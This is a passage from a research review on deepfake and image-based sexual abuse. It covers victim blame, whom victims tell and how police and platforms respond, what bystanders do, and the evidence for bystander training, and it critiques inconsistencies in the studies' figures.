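American respondents blamed victims more than British and Australian respondents did. Their average blame score for creation was 2.58, compared with 2.26 in the UK and 2.32 in Australia. They also saw less harm and held perpetrators less responsible. The paper's text and tables give different figures for some of the UK and Australian responsibility scores, but the US score is the lowest in both. The researchers suggest that conservatism or weaker laws in the US might explain these differences, but say they did not test either explanation.

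American participants also thought creating a deepfake harmed Black women less than East Asian or white women, with scores of 3.78, 4.05 and 4.11. The researchers had predicted that racist stereotypes would produce this difference. But it was one significant result among many comparisons, and they found no matching difference for sharing deepfakes, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

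All these effects were small. None of the differences accounted for more than about 4% of the variation in participants' answers.

The researchers had also predicted that participants would blame female victims more than male ones, and that men would blame victims more than women would. They report no significant difference in either case. The professionals who described a double standard could still be right, because they were mostly talking about women who had sent a picture, and none of the victims in the experiment had done so. But the result does suggest that people don't automatically blame a woman more than a man when she hasn't sent a picture.

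The finding that men blame deepfake victims no more than women do is sound for blame over a deepfake's creation but doubtful for blame over its sharing, because the paper's numbers on sharing conflict. For creation, men and women gave almost identical blame scores, 2.41 and 2.37. For sharing, the table of averages gives 2.61 for men and 2.34 for women. In a sample of this size, a gap that large should be clearly significant, with a test statistic of around 20. The paper reports 1.72, so either the averages or the test must be wrong.

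Even the creation result complicates the 2019 finding that men blame victims more. Men may be harsher mainly towards people who made or sent a sexual image, in which case the gap would close when the victim had done neither. But the experiment also took place five years later, in a different set of countries, and its participants were asked about one particular person rather than victims in general. Since Eaton and colleagues did not include real images for comparison, they can't tell which of these differences matters.

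## Whom victims tell, and what witnesses do

Victims who expect blame have a reason to keep quiet. Others do not think the abuse is serious enough to mention, and some ask for help and get none.

### Finding out

Most of the 15 deepfake victims whom Flynn and colleagues interviewed in 2024 learned about the images from the perpetrator, friends or relatives. Taylor was at work when messages arrived about a fake account. Poppy got an email linking to a website that showed the image, and still does not know who sent it. Threats always came directly from the person making them.

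Victims usually have to search for an image themselves to find out how far it has spread. In the earlier project's interviews, someone who supports victims said that victims "have to look for their own abuse online" before they can report it. Another described searching for a single image and getting ten pages of Google results.

### Deciding whether it is serious

Several victims in the 2024 interviews played down their experience when comparing it with physical violence. Ashanti said, "I was never physically harmed", but in the same answer described "being held hostage" with the photos. Talia said the lack of physical harm "makes you question yourself" about whether the perpetrator is really so bad. Page did not think the abuse was serious enough to report and planned to go to the police only if it escalated.

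Flynn and colleagues discuss these comparisons alongside the perpetrators' claims that nobody was hurt. A victim who denies the harm can sound like a perpetrator excusing himself, but may be giving up a claim to help. Because of Page's reasoning, the police never heard about the case.

People can also decide they are not victims because they took part in making the image. Louise, from the earlier project, had sent pictures to a colleague during an affair. When the colleague shared them, she did not see herself "as a victim" because sending them had been her choice.

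### Telling someone

The largest survey on disclosure is by Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025), in *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*. In mid-2023 they questioned 16,693 adults from YouGov's panels in the United States, Mexico, Australia, South Korea and six European countries, including Denmark and the Netherlands. Of these adults, 22.6% had experienced image-based sexual abuse since turning 18. The researchers asked those 3,189 people what they had done about their most significant experience:

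| What victims did | Share |
|---|---|
| Reported it to the police, an online-safety agency, a website or a search engine | 38.8% |
| Told someone, but did not report it | 14.3% |
| Told no one | 30.9% |
| Preferred not to say | 15.9% |

The 30.9% figure for victims who told no one is probably an underestimate. It rises to about 37% if we leave out the people who preferred not to say. The paper also states that a majority of victims (61.2%) did not formally report the abuse, but this figure includes everyone who declined to answer. Only 45.2% said they had not reported it.

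The 38.8% also includes people who only asked a website to take an image down, so it is not a rate of reporting to the police. The researchers weighted the combined results by population, so American answers count for far more than Danish ones. Other studies have found that many more victims stay silent. In an American study by Ruvalcaba and Eaton, which Umbach and colleagues cite, 73% of victims had turned to nobody for help.

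Victims in this research often kept silent because they were embarrassed. Zara, in the 2024 interviews, was "too embarrassed" to involve the police and didn't want to tell anyone. A Danish woman in the ten-country survey did not want other people to see the image, and a Mexican man kept quiet "so as not to be seen as weak". Others thought they had no grounds to complain, including a Dutch woman who wrote that nothing had gone online, "so I couldn't do anything".

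Telling someone can also go badly. Zoe, from the earlier project, was 13 when an older teenager sexually abused her and shared a picture of her. When she told her mother, her mother was disgusted that she had had sex. Zoe then played down what had happened, so she couldn't ask her mother to get the school to stop other pupils ridiculing her.

The most common response in the ten-country survey was to confront the perpetrator, who was often a current or former partner. For every action listed, more of the people who tried it called it unhelpful than helpful, so it is not unreasonable for a victim to expect little from reporting. This doesn't prove that those who acted would have been better off doing nothing, because people with the worst cases may be the most likely to act.

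### Police, platforms and schools

Three of the 15 victims in the 2024 interviews tried to report the abuse to the police, who took no action. Kim reported it twice and was told to get a new phone number. Talia said the police advised her to "just delete the photo", which could have destroyed evidence. Three cases are too few to show how Australian police usually respond. Page did not report the abuse, partly because she expected the police not to care. None of the ten perpetrators had faced a legal penalty.

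The earlier project found similar problems in the UK. When Heather reported her case, an officer told her, "I guess you've learnt your lesson". She felt so unsafe that she asked a friend to come over that night. Vicky said talking to the police felt like being told off by a teacher.

Victims faced legal obstacles as well as unsympathetic officers. At the time, the law in England and Wales required proof that the person sharing an image meant to cause distress. Julia's ex-partner had used her pictures in a fake profile on a pornography website and invited people to rape her. The police told her they lacked evidence of intent, because they believed he had never wanted her to find out. Victims also had no automatic right to anonymity. Lucy said this alone would stop her from reporting again, even if the police promised to be sympathetic.

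Very few of the people the project interviewed had seen the perpetrator convicted, but the police sometimes helped in other ways. After Sarah's ex-boyfriend posted faked pornography of her, an officer phoned him with a warning, and the pictures came down within about 20 minutes. Some victims welcomed this kind of intervention, while others felt it let the perpetrator off.

*Preventing image-based abuse in Australia* cites figures from Victoria, where police recorded 2,055 offences in the four years to mid-2019, and 478 of them resulted in a sentence. Some of the other cases may still have been in progress.

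One recent Australian case did end in a conviction. William Yeates, a 20-year-old from Adelaide, was the first person prosecuted under the federal deepfake law of 2024. He had turned photos from a teenager's social media account into pornographic images and videos and posted them online. In October 2026 a judge sentenced him to two years and three months in prison but suspended the whole term on a three-year good-behaviour bond, according to The Queenslander's *‘Degrading’: deepfake porn offender spared time in jail* (2026). The article does not say who alerted the police, so the case is weak evidence that police now respond better when victims come forward.

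The victims in the earlier project cared more about getting the images removed than about punishment. They found that platforms' removal procedures were often slow and complicated, and that success sometimes depended on knowing someone at the company. Lucy thought pornography websites could "just wash their hands of it".

There is less evidence about schools and employers. Zoe's story shows how a school can remain unaware of the abuse behind the bullying. Images can also spread through workplaces. Jesse, a perpetrator in the 2024 interviews, sent faked images of an ex-partner to WhatsApp groups connected with their workplace.

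### Whether blame keeps victims silent

Some victims are blamed when they ask for help, which can discourage them from asking again. After her mother's reaction, Zoe did not ask the school for help. Heather thought that if the police had no sympathy for her, probably nobody else would either.

It is harder to show that fear of blame explains why so many victims tell no one. Zara could have been embarrassed about a fake nude even if everyone agreed that it was not her fault. Page expected indifference from the police, and Lucy objected to the lack of anonymity. Neither the interviews nor the ten-country survey compared disclosure between victims who expected blame and those who did not.

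The broader claim therefore relies partly on research into other sexual violence. Flynn and colleagues liken the difficulty of reporting deepfakes to that of reporting sexual violence in general. The comparison is reasonable, since victims may face the same police officers and attitudes. But telling people about an image may lead them to look at it, which deters victims of image-based abuse in particular. So we can't assume that findings about how often blame silences rape victims also apply to image-based abuse.

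### What witnesses did

Witnesses can also object to image-based abuse or report it. For *Preventing image-based abuse in Australia*, Flynn, Cama and Scott surveyed 245 people in May and June 2019 and held 35 focus groups with 219 participants. The focus groups drew on the same people as the survey, so the two samples are not independent.

In the survey, 64.1% had witnessed or become aware of image-based abuse. This is unlikely to be the rate for Australia as a whole, because the researchers recruited volunteers through flyers, university campuses and Facebook, and about two-thirds of them were women. A nationally representative survey by the eSafety Commissioner in 2017 found a rate of 19%, although it counted only people who had received a nude or sexual photo that they knew or suspected was shared without consent.

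Some witnesses did not recognise what they had seen. Twenty-six people said they had witnessed at least one behaviour on the researchers' list, such as upskirting, but later said they had never witnessed "non-consensual imagery".

Of the 149 people who described their most recent experience, 68 (45.6%) said or did something. The table shows their main actions and how many thought each one helped. They could choose more than one action.

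| Action | Took it | Found it helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Confronted the perpetrator | 38 | 20 |
| Told a friend, relative or colleague | 34 | 15 |
| Supported the victim | 32 | 24 |
| Distanced themselves from the perpetrator | 32 | 22 |
| Informed the victim | 18 | 13 |
| Confronted the perpetrator with another person | 17 | 13 |
| Reported the perpetrator to the police or another official | 10 | 7 |
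| Flagged the content to the provider or platform | 10 | 2 |
| Threatened the perpetrator or took physical action | 9 | 5 |
| Reported the perpetrator to the provider or platform | 5 | 3 |

These numbers are small and reflect witnesses' views, not victims'. Still, witnesses viewed supporting the victim and joining someone else to confront the perpetrator favorably, and flagging content unfavorably. Only 18 of the 149 witnesses told the victim. Some victims would have known already, and 47% of the witnesses did not know the victim, which would make telling them harder.

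### What stops people from acting

The 81 witnesses who did nothing rated possible reasons from 1 to 5. The highest-rated reasons were that they did not feel comfortable (3.43) and did not think it was their responsibility (3.22). Fear that the perpetrator would physically attack them was rated lowest, at 1.68.

Physical safety was a much bigger concern in the focus groups, but this depended on the scenario. When a man or woman secretly took a photo up a stranger's skirt on a train, participants worried that the perpetrator might become violent, especially if he was a large man. In the other scenario, where a friend shows the group a nude picture from someone they have just started seeing, participants worried more about their friends' reactions and about looking like a "killjoy" or "the morality police". Most of the real incidents in the survey involved sharing images, which may be why few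 witnesses had feared an attack.

Participants said they would find it easier to act if they knew the victim or had other people's support. A close friendship with the perpetrator could make acting easier or harder, since some participants thought a good friend would accept criticism, while others did not want to risk the friendship.

In the survey, 85.3% of people who acted had their friends' support or believed they would have it, compared with 66.7% of those who did nothing. The researchers connect this to earlier findings that people underestimate how much others would back them. But the people who did nothing may have judged their friends correctly. Louis, a perpetrator in the 2024 interviews, said his friends admired his deepfakes and that nobody told him not to send them.

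### Differences between men and women

Men in the bystander survey were somewhat more likely than women to have acted (52.4% against 42.0%), but with only 42 men and 100 women, the gap could easily be due to chance. In the much larger 2019 survey of 6,109 people, women were more likely to have intervened.

Men and women differed more clearly in their reasons for doing nothing. Men were more likely to say the situation was harmless (3.30 against 2.16 for women) or did not concern them (3.55 against 2.07). Women were more likely to say they felt uncomfortable (3.60 against 2.75) or feared others would harass the victim (2.29 against 1.50). Among those who acted, a larger share of men confronted the perpetrator (68.2% against 47.6%) and a larger share of women supported the victim (52.4% against 36.4%), but these groups were also small.

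When asked directly, focus group participants consistently said the perpetrator's gender would not change their response, but their other comments suggested it would. Several women who were willing to challenge a woman on the train would not challenge a man, because they feared for their safety. Some men said they would be less likely to step in if both people were women.

*Image-based abuse*, a shorter 2022 paper on these gender differences, uses the same survey. It says that "few respondents" took action, which is harsh given that almost half the witnesses did. Flynn, Cama and Scott (2025) expand the study into a book, *Image-based sexual abuse and bystander intervention*, with chapters on attitudes, barriers and gender, and connect it to recent deepfakes of celebrities such as Taylor Swift. The book adds mainly discussion rather than new evidence, since the survey and focus groups date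 from 2019.

### The case for bystander training

Training could plausibly help with several of these problems by teaching people to recognise the abuse, respond safely and understand the law. Only 51.4% of respondents in the bystander survey thought that sharing an intimate image without permission was a crime where they lived, although they all lived in places with laws against image-based abuse. The different reasons that men and women gave also suggest that training needs different messages for people who think the abuse is harmless and people who want to help but feel unsafe.

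Some evidence, mostly from universities, suggests that bystander training works against other forms of sexual violence. One program, Bringing in the Bystander, uses three 90-minute sessions to teach students how to intervene safely. *Preventing image-based abuse in Australia* summarises several reviews of such programs, which generally found better attitudes, more confidence and more reported intervention. But a 2013 review of 12 studies found larger effects on confidence and intentions than on behaviour, and a 2018 review found that the benefits faded over time. A 2019 review of 44 studies found that only a third had measured what people did after the training.

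There is much less evidence for image-based sexual abuse. Kromann and Flynn (2025), in *Bystander Intervention in Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, searched for research on bystanders and found only 17 studies that met their criteria. Their summary covers attitudes, types of intervention and barriers, but does not mention any tests of training. Success on campuses may not carry over, because a student who sees a friend in danger at a party may be able to prevent an assault, while someone who receives an image on their phone often learns of the abuse after it has begun. The recipient can support the victim, challenge the sender or refuse to pass the image on, but may not be able to undo the first share.

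People's stated intentions are also a poor guide to what they will do. In the larger 2019 survey, 68% said that they would object if someone showed them an image without consent, or would like to object but would not know how. Of those who had witnessed the abuse and had a chance to intervene, 46% did so. The two figures describe different groups, and the 68% includes people who did not know how to object, so the 22-point gap does not measure how many people failed to act as they said they would. But it is a good reason not to judge training by what participants say they would do.

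Mainwaring, Scott and Gabbert (2026), in *Situational facilitators and barriers of bystander intervention intent in image-based sexual abuse*, say that most bystanders do not intervene and that researchers know little about why. Their study looks at which situations make people more or less willing to step in, but like earlier research, it measures intent rather than action.

The existing evidence justifies trying bystander training for image-based sexual abuse, but not assuming that it works. Researchers could test it by assigning some people to training and others to a waiting list, then asking both groups months later whether they had come across the abuse and what they had done. They should also ask victims whether the help they received made any difference.
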